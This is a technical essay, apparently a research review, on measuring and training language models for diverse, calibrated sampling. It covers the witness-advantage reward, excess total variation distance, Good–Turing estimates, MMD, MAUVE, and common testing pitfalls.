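Reinforcement learning usually rewards individual replies, which doesn't work for calibration because no single reply is right or wrong. One could instead reward a whole group of replies for having the right proportions. But GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each reply's reward with the group average, so if every reply in the group gets the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

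The solution in *Sample What You Say* is the "witness advantage", which gives each reply a reward of

2 × (target probability of its answer − share of the other replies with the same answer).

Suppose the target is 70% heads and 30% tails, and a group of 64 replies contains 60 heads and 4 tails. For each heads reply, 59 of the other 63 replies also say heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.94) = −0.47. For each tails reply, it is 2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.50. After subtracting the group average of −0.41, each heads reply gets −0.06 and each tails reply gets 0.92, so training makes tails more likely. Without this subtraction, training on the rewards would, in expectation, reduce the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. The subtraction adds a slight bias towards concentrated answers, and this bias gets smaller as the group grows.

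The researchers trained one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 80 targets and tested it on five new families of distributions. They subtracted the TV that a perfect sampler would have by chance, so the ideal score is 0. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| New families | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
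| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

The witness advantage had the lowest error on new families, although at 0.376 it was still large. Supervised training was more accurate on familiar families with new parameters, with an excess TV of 0.094 against 0.161 for the witness advantage. However, supervised training did a lot of damage to the model's other abilities, while the witness advantage didn't noticeably harm them.

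The method did much better on questions with at most six possible answers. Training on urn draws and international opinion questions removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on questions about book preferences, which the model had not seen in training. When the prompts no longer stated the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from the balls in the urn, the error still fell by 56% to 69%. The training also lowered the MMLU score slightly, by 2.1 percentage points.

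These results are about frequencies, and there are reasons to doubt they carry over to coverage of rare answers. Leaving out an answer with a target probability of 0.001 adds only about a millionth to the sum of squared differences, so the model is barely penalized for missing rare answers. The method also rewards only answers that appear in a group, so an answer the model almost never gives will rarely get a reward.

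A simpler reward in the same paper has the opposite tendency. It uses only the sign of the witness advantage, so a reply gets +1 if its answer is too rare among the other replies and −1 if it is too common. In a group of 64 replies, an answer with a target of 0.1% counts as too rare if none of the other 63 replies gives it, and as too common if even one does, because its share is then 1/63, or 1.6%. The average reward for that answer therefore stays positive until the model gives it about 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as it should.

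This is bad for calibration. On training targets with many rare outcomes, the median TV ended at 0.60 with the simpler reward and at 0.10 with the witness advantage. But it could be good for coverage, because an answer with a probability of 0.011 needs only about 270 draws for a 95% chance of appearing, instead of about 3,000. That gain isn't guaranteed, since under the theory the simpler reward can eliminate some rare answers. The paper's comparison uses TV, which doesn't measure how many of the rare answers appeared.

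So training for calibration may or may not improve coverage. Calibration Fine-Tuning increased variety in most models, but it isn't clear how much of the added variety came from valid answers. The witness advantage improved calibration with less harm to other abilities, but it was tested on a single small model, and there is no evidence about recall. Spectrum tuning has the best evidence of improving both calibration and coverage, and its training data included long lists of valid answers as well as samples with known frequencies.

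### What about closed models?

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models that are small by 2026 standards. The largest models tested have 14 billion parameters for Spectrum tuning and 27 billion for Calibration Fine-Tuning. Outsiders usually can't repeat these experiments on closed models, because they would need the weights for training and the pretrained version for comparison. Companies also rarely provide the full probabilities that some tests use.

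The uneven server patrols of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the repeated answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 are still good evidence that closed models from 2026 can fail at individual requirements. The GPT-5.5 example of Valparaíso is weaker evidence because Banayeeanzade and colleagues present it as an illustration with one prompt.

None of these studies measured both calibration and coverage for the same closed model on the same questions. Results from the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models suggest that closed models would give mostly valid answers with a lot of repetition, and the GPT-5.5 example fits that pattern. But the example doesn't show how many other cities GPT-5.5 would name in a thousand draws, or whether a method that evened out the frequencies of the cities would add any new cities.

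## What a test of each requirement needs

A test compares a model's output with a reference, and each requirement needs a different one. Testing coverage requires a list of the valid answers, or at least a way to recognize one, and testing calibration requires target probabilities. For distribution matching, the usual reference is a sample of whole outputs, because few target distributions are simple enough to write down. The number of draws needed also varies. A few hundred are enough to check a uniform sampler's coverage of the fifty states, but tens of thousands may be too few to check the joint distribution of answers to a dozen survey questions.

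### What an absent answer shows

If an answer never appears in n independent draws, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because an answer with probability 3/n would be absent from n draws only about 5% of the time. If Wyoming never appears in 100 draws, the limit is 3%, so its probability could still be the full 2%. If it is still absent after 3,000 draws, the limit is 0.1%. The limit never reaches zero, so a sample can show that an answer is rare but not that it is impossible.

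To check whether Wyoming comes up too rarely, a tester needs 149 draws. A model that gives Wyoming 2% of the time would produce it at least once in 95% of such samples. This works only if the tester picked Wyoming before looking at the results, because even a uniform sampler misses about 2.5 states on average in 149 draws, and more than nine in ten such samples lack at least one state. If the tester is looking for any missing state, the sample has to be large enough that a uniform sampler is likely to produce all fifty. That takes 341 draws, the number from the coupon collector's problem.

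The list of valid answers also has to fit the question. Wong (2026), in *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, points out that "Name a state" could mean a state of matter. A tester whose list had only US states would wrongly mark "liquid" as invalid.

### The probability of a new answer

Without a list of valid answers, we can't calculate recall, but we can still learn something about what a sample is missing from the repetitions in it. Suppose a model names a random city twenty times. It says Lisbon nine times, Kyoto five times, Nairobi twice, and Quito, Oslo, Perth and Lima once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw is a new city is the number of cities seen exactly once divided by the number of draws, which here is 4/20, or 20%.

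To see why this works, set one draw aside and check whether its city appears among the other nineteen. It does if the city is Lisbon, Kyoto or Nairobi. For the other four cities it doesn't, so four of the twenty draws would have been new. (Strictly speaking, this estimates the chance of a new city after nineteen draws, which is close enough.)

The estimate can help decide when to stop sampling. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues use it in conformal prediction for models that provide only samples. They define the missing mass as the probability that the correct answer is not yet among the draws. They show that the best way to spread a limited number of draws over many prompts is to keep sampling each prompt while one more draw would reduce its missing mass by more than a set threshold.

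That rule suits a search for one correct answer, but it could mislead someone who wants many different answers. If every story a model writes is new, the missing mass stays close to 100% and another draw hardly reduces it. The rule would end sampling almost immediately, although each further draw would add a new story.

A low unseen probability also doesn't imply high recall, because it measures only how likely the model's next answer is to be new. The California-heavy sampler, which says California 87% of the time, produces about 12 different states in 100 draws. Its Good–Turing estimate then averages only 10%, although about 38 of the fifty states are missing, because the missing states are all rare. For the sampler that never says Wyoming, the estimate eventually falls to zero with Wyoming still missing, because it contains no information about valid answers that the model never gives.

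### How many answers are still unseen?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, try to estimate the number of unseen answers instead of their probability. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list twenty mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and counted names that led to the same page as one theorem. They used the number of theorems seen once, twice and so on to predict how many new ones would appear in an additional sample t times as large.

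The basic formula for such predictions is

new answers ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …,

where n₁ is the number of answers seen once, n₂ the number seen twice and so on. For the twenty city names and t = 1, it gives 4 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 new cities in another twenty draws. (Kyoto and Lisbon, seen five and nine times, each add 1.) For t = 10, it gives about a billion, because Lisbon's term is now 10⁹. Li and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms and ignores answers seen more than k times, where k is 6, 8 or 10.

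Including an estimate of unseen answers can change the ranking of models. GPT-3.5 produced 868 different theorems and GPT-4o produced 702, but the estimated totals, including unseen theorems, were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what was in it. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. However, the totals of 1,064 and 1,189 use t = 100. The paper reports that the estimates level off at around t = 80, which might suggest that the models have few theorems left to give. But the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data. Each theorem seen once contributes

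t × (1 − (t/(t + 1))ᵏ)

to the estimate. With k = 8, the best value for most models, this is 7.7 at t = 100 and can never exceed 8. The other terms approach fixed values in the same way. So the short-range predictions are well supported, but the totals are much less certain.

The counts also depend on the prompt and the sampling temperature. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all increased both the observed and the estimated number of theorems. Because the answers came in lists of twenty, the estimates apply to further lists, not to single answers given to separate users.

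### A perfect sampler's score is not zero

For calibration, the tester counts how often each answer appears and compares the shares with the target. Even a perfect sampler's shares are slightly off in a finite sample. In 100 draws from a uniform sampler over 50 states, each state's share differs from 2% by about 1.1 percentage points on average. These differences add up to about 0.54 across the 50 states, and the total variation distance (TV) is half of that, 0.27. In 10,000 draws, TV falls to 0.03.

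For k equally likely answers and n draws, a perfect sampler's expected TV is roughly

√((k − 1) / (2πn)),

provided that there are at least a couple of draws per answer. Unequal targets have less of this noise. With two equally likely answers, such as the Dakotas, a perfect sampler's TV in 100 draws is only 0.04. A TV of 0.2 would therefore be a serious failure on the Dakotas and better than perfect sampling usually achieves on the states.

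*Sample What You Say* corrects for this with excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same target and number of draws. The researchers find this average by simulating the perfect sampler many times. They mostly used 500 draws per target. If a model has a TV of 0.35 on the states in 100 draws, and a perfect sampler averages 0.27, the model's excess TV is 0.08.

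Excess TV is zero for a perfect sampler on every target, but it isn't an estimate of the true distance. A model that always answers California has a true TV of 0.98. Its measured TV is also 0.98 in every sample, since its answers don't vary. The correction still subtracts sampling noise that this model doesn't have, which leaves an excess of 0.71 with 100 draws and 0.95 with 10,000. Scores from different sample sizes are therefore still hard to compare when the errors are large.

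The excess can also be negative. A small negative value is just luck, but a large one suggests that the draws aren't independent. The alphabetical sampler names every state exactly twice in 100 draws, so its measured TV is 0 and its excess is −0.27.

When a model's probabilities are available, a tester can calculate TV directly from them and avoid the error that chance adds. For closed models, the tester can only take more draws or use fewer groups. With 1,000 exam questions, for example, chance adds only about 0.02 to the TV over four answer positions.

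### Testing a match and learning a distribution

When the set of possible answers is large, testing whether a model is close to its target takes far fewer draws than finding which answers have the wrong probability.

If the target is uniform over k answers, we can test whether the model matches it by counting the pairs of draws that have the same answer. If the model is uniform, each pair has the same answer with probability 1/k. If its TV distance from uniform is at least ε, that probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. For ε = 0.1, this is at least 4% higher than for a uniform model. We can detect this small difference because n draws give about n²/2 pairs to count.

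This test needs a number of draws proportional to √k/ε², while learning the whole distribution to within ε needs a number proportional to k/ε². These are standard results in statistics, and no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. The table gives approximate numbers of draws for ε = 0.1. With the number listed for testing, the test is wrong at most about 5% of the time in either direction. The number listed for learning is the number of draws at which a perfect sampler's expected TV falls to 0.1.

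| Equally likely answers | Draws to test the match | Draws to learn the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50 states | 800 | 800 |
| 10,000 book titles | 12,000 | 160,000 |

For the states, the test needs no fewer draws than estimating the whole distribution, so the tester might as well estimate it. For the book titles, the test needs about a thirteenth as many draws as estimation does. But passing it would show only that the TV distance is probably below 0.1, and the model could still omit hundreds of titles.

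A significance test should also be reported with the size of the error. With enough draws, the test will reject a model whose total variation distance from the target distribution is 0.001, which hardly matters for most purposes, while with too few it will pass a model with serious faults.

### Whole outputs have too many combinations

Ten yes/no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Suppose all are equally likely and a perfect sampler completes the questionnaire 1,000 times. Its TV averages about 0.013 on each question but 0.38 over whole combinations, because 38% of the combinations don't appear. Reducing the TV over combinations to 0.05 would take about 65,000 questionnaires.

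Checking only pairs of questions catches many mismatches, but not all of them. It is easy to do, since there are just 45 pairs with four combinations of answers each. But suppose people always answer yes to an even number of three questions, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Each question then gets 50% yes answers, and the answers to any two questions look unrelated. A model that answers all three at random would match people on every question and every pair. Yet half of its questionnaires would contain patterns that no person gives, so its TV over all three answers is 0.5.

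For stories or essays, we can't even list the combinations. The alternative is a two-sample test, which compares a sample from the model with a sample from the target. It works like this:

1. Choose a measure of how different two samples are, and apply it to the model's outputs and the human ones.
2. Mix all the outputs together, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the difference again.
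3. Repeat the random split many times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two samples probably come from different distributions.

The shuffling limits false alarms, but the test can detect only differences that the measure in step 1 captures. One option is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did with simulated employees. A classifier may succeed because of something trivial, such as the model's punctuation, or fail because it is too simple to detect a real difference.

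### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is another such measure. It needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. The squared MMD is

average similarity within the model's sample + average similarity within the human sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and the result is close to zero.

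The simplest kernel gives 1 to identical answers and 0 to all other pairs. *Sample What You Say* uses it to train models on finite sets of answers, where the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's, so large errors get more weight. On the state question, the California-heavy sampler has a squared MMD of 0.74, and the sampler that names one state per region has 0.24. Their TV distances are 0.85 and 0.92, which reverses the ranking. The no-Wyoming sampler has a squared MMD of only 0.0004, so this measure is a poor way to find a missing answer.

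The exact-match kernel doesn't work for long texts. No two lighthouse stories are identical, so every similarity is 0, and so is the squared MMD between a thousand lighthouse stories and a thousand soup recipes. For text, the kernel has to measure partial similarity, usually by comparing embeddings. The paper suggests this as a next step for its training method.

The choice of kernel determines what the test can detect. A kernel that multiplies embeddings together compares only the average embedding of each sample. Stories might be scored, for example, from −1 for tragic to +1 for cheerful. If people write equal numbers of tragic and cheerful stories and the model writes only bittersweet ones that score 0, both averages are 0 and the test finds no difference. More flexible kernels can detect any difference between the embeddings if the samples are large enough, but they can't detect differences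 in features that the embeddings leave out.

### MAUVE

MAUVE, a score from 2021, also uses embeddings to compare human and generated text. The software sorts the embedded texts into clusters and calculates what share of each sample falls in each cluster. As Wong explains, MAUVE then uses KL divergence to compare each distribution with a range of mixtures of the two. The mixtures range from almost entirely human text to almost entirely model text, whereas JS divergence uses only the half-and-half mixture. The pairs of divergences form a curve, and the score is the area under it. A higher score means a closer match.

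MAUVE's curve shows both how much the model produces text that people rarely write and how much it fails to produce text that people often write. The score combines these two failures into one number, so two models with the same score can have opposite problems. MAUVE also doesn't measure differences within a cluster. If all biographies of botanists form one cluster, calling every botanist Elara doesn't change the score.

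Wong points out that the score relies on a good embedding model and an agreed collection of reference texts. Similarity also depends on the purpose. New York is closer to Philadelphia than to San Francisco on a map, but its skyline and cultural role are arguably more like San Francisco's. An embedding model provides only one set of distances, which may not suit the task.

MMD and MAUVE normally treat a sample as an unordered collection, so shuffling the outputs doesn't change the score. The alphabetical sampler would score excellently on both. A test for dependence has to compare longer units, such as pairs of consecutive replies or complete games of rock-paper-scissors.

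### Why the test needs a second human sample

When the reference is itself a sample, it contains chance variation too. In the example of ten yes/no questions with all combinations equally likely, two perfect samples of 1,000 questionnaires have an average TV of 0.53 from each other, compared with 0.38 between one such sample and the exact target. A model that scored 0.53 against 1,000 real people would therefore be doing as well as another 1,000 people, even though the score looks poor.

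A tester can't calculate this baseline for stories and has to measure it with a second human sample of the same size. Yang and colleagues did this for their coverage measure and averaged the results over fifty random splits of the human data, which reduces the influence of any one split. The same approach works for MMD, MAUVE and classifiers.

The two human samples should be as independent as the model's draws. Yang and colleagues didn't balance their fan fiction by author, so excerpts by one writer could end up in both samples. If that happened often, the samples would resemble each other more than samples from different writers would, and the baseline would be too high. Putting all of an author's excerpts in the same sample would be safer.

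### Invalid answers that disappear

Many tests discard invalid answers and rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. If a model names a European city half the time and otherwise names each of the fifty states equally often, its TV after rescaling is 0, although half of its answers are wrong.

This is harmless if the tester also reports validity, as Sorensen and colleagues do, because a reader can then bound the TV with invalid answers included. If validity is v and the TV after rescaling is d, that TV is at least the larger of d and 1 − v, and at most their sum. The pretrained models in that study had a validity of about 50%, so their TV with invalid answers included must have been about 0.5 or more, however low their JS divergence was.

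The alternative is to keep invalid answers as a separate group with a target probability of zero, as *SimpleStrat* does for the Llama models. TV or JS divergence is then safer than KL(model‖target), which becomes infinite if there is any invalid answer.

A test of coverage should measure validity separately too. The 2024 paper on SimpleStrat reports a gain in recall with no loss of precision, the share of replies that are valid. In a later dissertation, Wong reports a 10% reduction in precision and calls it minor. That reduction may be acceptable to someone who can check the answers, but measuring recall alone wouldn't reveal it.

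### Judges that split or merge answers

Errors in deciding which outputs count as the same answer affect all the requirements, but they especially distort estimates of unseen answers. Suppose a model has exactly ten possible answers, and a faulty program treats 5% of its replies as new answers because of unusual wording. After 100 draws, the program counts 15 answers instead of 10, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer is about 5% when it should be close to zero. After 1,000 draws, the count is 60. More data makes the count worse because each draw can add another error.

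A program that merges different answers has the opposite effect, so a model can seem to have run out of answers when it hasn't. Checking the answers seen only once by hand is an easy precaution, since the Good–Turing estimate depends entirely on them.

For theorems, Li and colleagues could use web pages to decide which names were equivalent. For open-ended questions about dream jobs and uses of language models, they counted two replies as the same if their embeddings were closer than a threshold. They set this threshold from the distances between replies from all nine models, so a model's count depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. When they varied the threshold, the share of estimated answers that had appeared stayed at 20–25% for the top six models. This suggests that the share is robust to the choice of threshold, but doesn't show that the counts are.

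People don't fully agree about validity either. When Sorensen and colleagues asked annotators whether replies to open-ended prompts were valid, pairs of annotators agreed 73% of the time. Each reply had four annotators and needed three votes to count as valid, so a single mistake matters less. But a small difference in yield between two models could still come from the annotators' judgements.

### Draws from one conversation

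Lists can look too varied because the model avoids repeating itself. Answers from one conversation can look too uneven if the model sticks to its first idea.

Suppose a model picks a US state uniformly at random at the start of each conversation and gives that state as all ten of its answers. Fifty conversations produce 500 answers but only fifty independent choices. The total variation distance (TV) from uniform averages 0.36, whereas 500 independent draws would give about 0.12. A tester who treated the answers as independent would report an excess TV of 0.24, even though the model's first reply is perfectly calibrated.

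Sampling each answer in a fresh conversation avoids this. If the application involves long conversations or lists, the tester should treat each conversation as one observation and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between conversations.

Even careful studies mix answers from separate requests with multiple answers from one request. Yang and colleagues asked the models for several distinct uses of a rope in each reply. This probably made the answers more varied than separate requests would have, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the models covered less than people did.

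### Test settings that differ from real use

A test result applies to a model with a particular prompt and sampling settings. For the fan fiction, Yang and colleagues used a filter that keeps the most likely tokens until they make up 90% of the probability and discards the rest. They also penalized repeated tokens. The filter removes unlikely continuations that might have led to unusual stories, so it may account for some of the gap between the models and people.

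Li and colleagues tested this kind of filter. The models produced the most theorems at a temperature of 1 with no filter, and the researchers used those settings for all their experiments. The settings are reasonable for finding out what a model can produce, but they would overstate the variety that users get from a product with a lower temperature or a filter.

Testers can't set the temperature of some models, and Wong left out GPT-5 for this reason. The default settings are arguably the right ones for a calibration test of such a model anyway, since they are what users get. If the product adds its own instructions to every prompt, the test needs them too.

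### Choosing a measure by the data available

The slides for *SimpleStrat* give a rule for measuring diversity that depends on whether you know all the correct answers and, if you do, whether you have access to the model's probabilities.

- If both answers are yes, measure the KL divergence from the correct distribution.
- If you know the answers but not the probabilities, measure recall.
- If you don't know the answers, measure the distance between embeddings.

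The rule is practical and works reasonably well for SimpleStrat's own benchmark, where all valid answers are supposed to be equally likely. A model with a KL divergence of zero on that benchmark would therefore also have the best possible expected recall for independent draws.

As a general rule, though, it can lead to the wrong requirement, because neither question concerns what the answers are for. Suppose a landlord uses a closed model to run a lottery among fifty applicants for a flat. Under the rule, the landlord would test recall, since the applicants are known and the probabilities aren't. But a model that picked one applicant 87% of the time could still have perfect recall in 5,000 draws, so a grossly unfair lottery could pass the test.

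The opposite mistake is possible with an open model. Suppose the programmer with the booking system wants all 366 dates, and the model never gives 29 February but gives every other date equally often. The rule recommends KL divergence, which is 0.004 bits in the order KL(model‖target). That looks nearly perfect, although the most important date is missing.

*SimpleStrat* justifies using recall for closed models by saying that reliable estimates of their probabilities "would require extensive sampling". Precise estimates do require it, since even a perfect sampler would have a TV of about 0.21 from uniform in the paper's 100 draws on a question with 28.7 valid answers, the benchmark's average. But a large error can be detected without a precise estimate. GPT-4's 87% for California implies a TV of at least 0.85 from uniform, far above the 0.27 that chance would produce.

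The 100 replies used to measure recall also show how often each answer occurred, so the paper could have reported excess TV for GPT-4o without more sampling. It could also have calculated expected recall for the Llama models from their probabilities. Readers could then have compared both kinds of model on both requirements.

Embedding distance is the weakest of the three options, since it measures neither coverage nor calibration. To test creative writing, Wong generated pairs of plot outlines for the same prompt and measured the distance between them. With SimpleStrat, GPT-4o's outlines were as far apart at temperature 0 as they normally are at temperature 1. This is decent evidence that the method makes two outlines less alike, but it doesn't show which plots are missing or whether some come up too often. Wong acknowledges that measuring diversity in general is an open problem.

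It would be better to choose the requirement first, based on the harm each kind of failure would do, and then check what data are available. If the right data don't exist, the tester can collect them or report that the requirement remains untested, rather than substitute a result for a different requirement. The table lists what each test needs.

| Requirement | Reference | Measure | Draws | Typical error |
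|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, with a list | All valid answers | Recall and validity | About 3/p for one named answer of probability p; 341 for fifty equally likely states | Treating an absent answer as impossible |
| Coverage, without a list | A way to recognize valid answers | Number of distinct valid answers; Good–Turing estimate | Until new valid answers become rare enough for the task | Treating a low unseen probability as high recall |
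| Calibration | A grouping and its target probabilities | Excess TV | About 800 for fifty equally likely states, to reduce chance error to 0.1 | Comparing raw TV across different targets or sample sizes |
| Distribution matching | A sample of whole outputs, plus a second one as a baseline | Two-sample test with a classifier or MMD; MAUVE as a summary score | About 65,000 for ten yes/no questions with a known uniform target, to reduce chance error to 0.05; no general figure for stories | Checking each question or feature separately |
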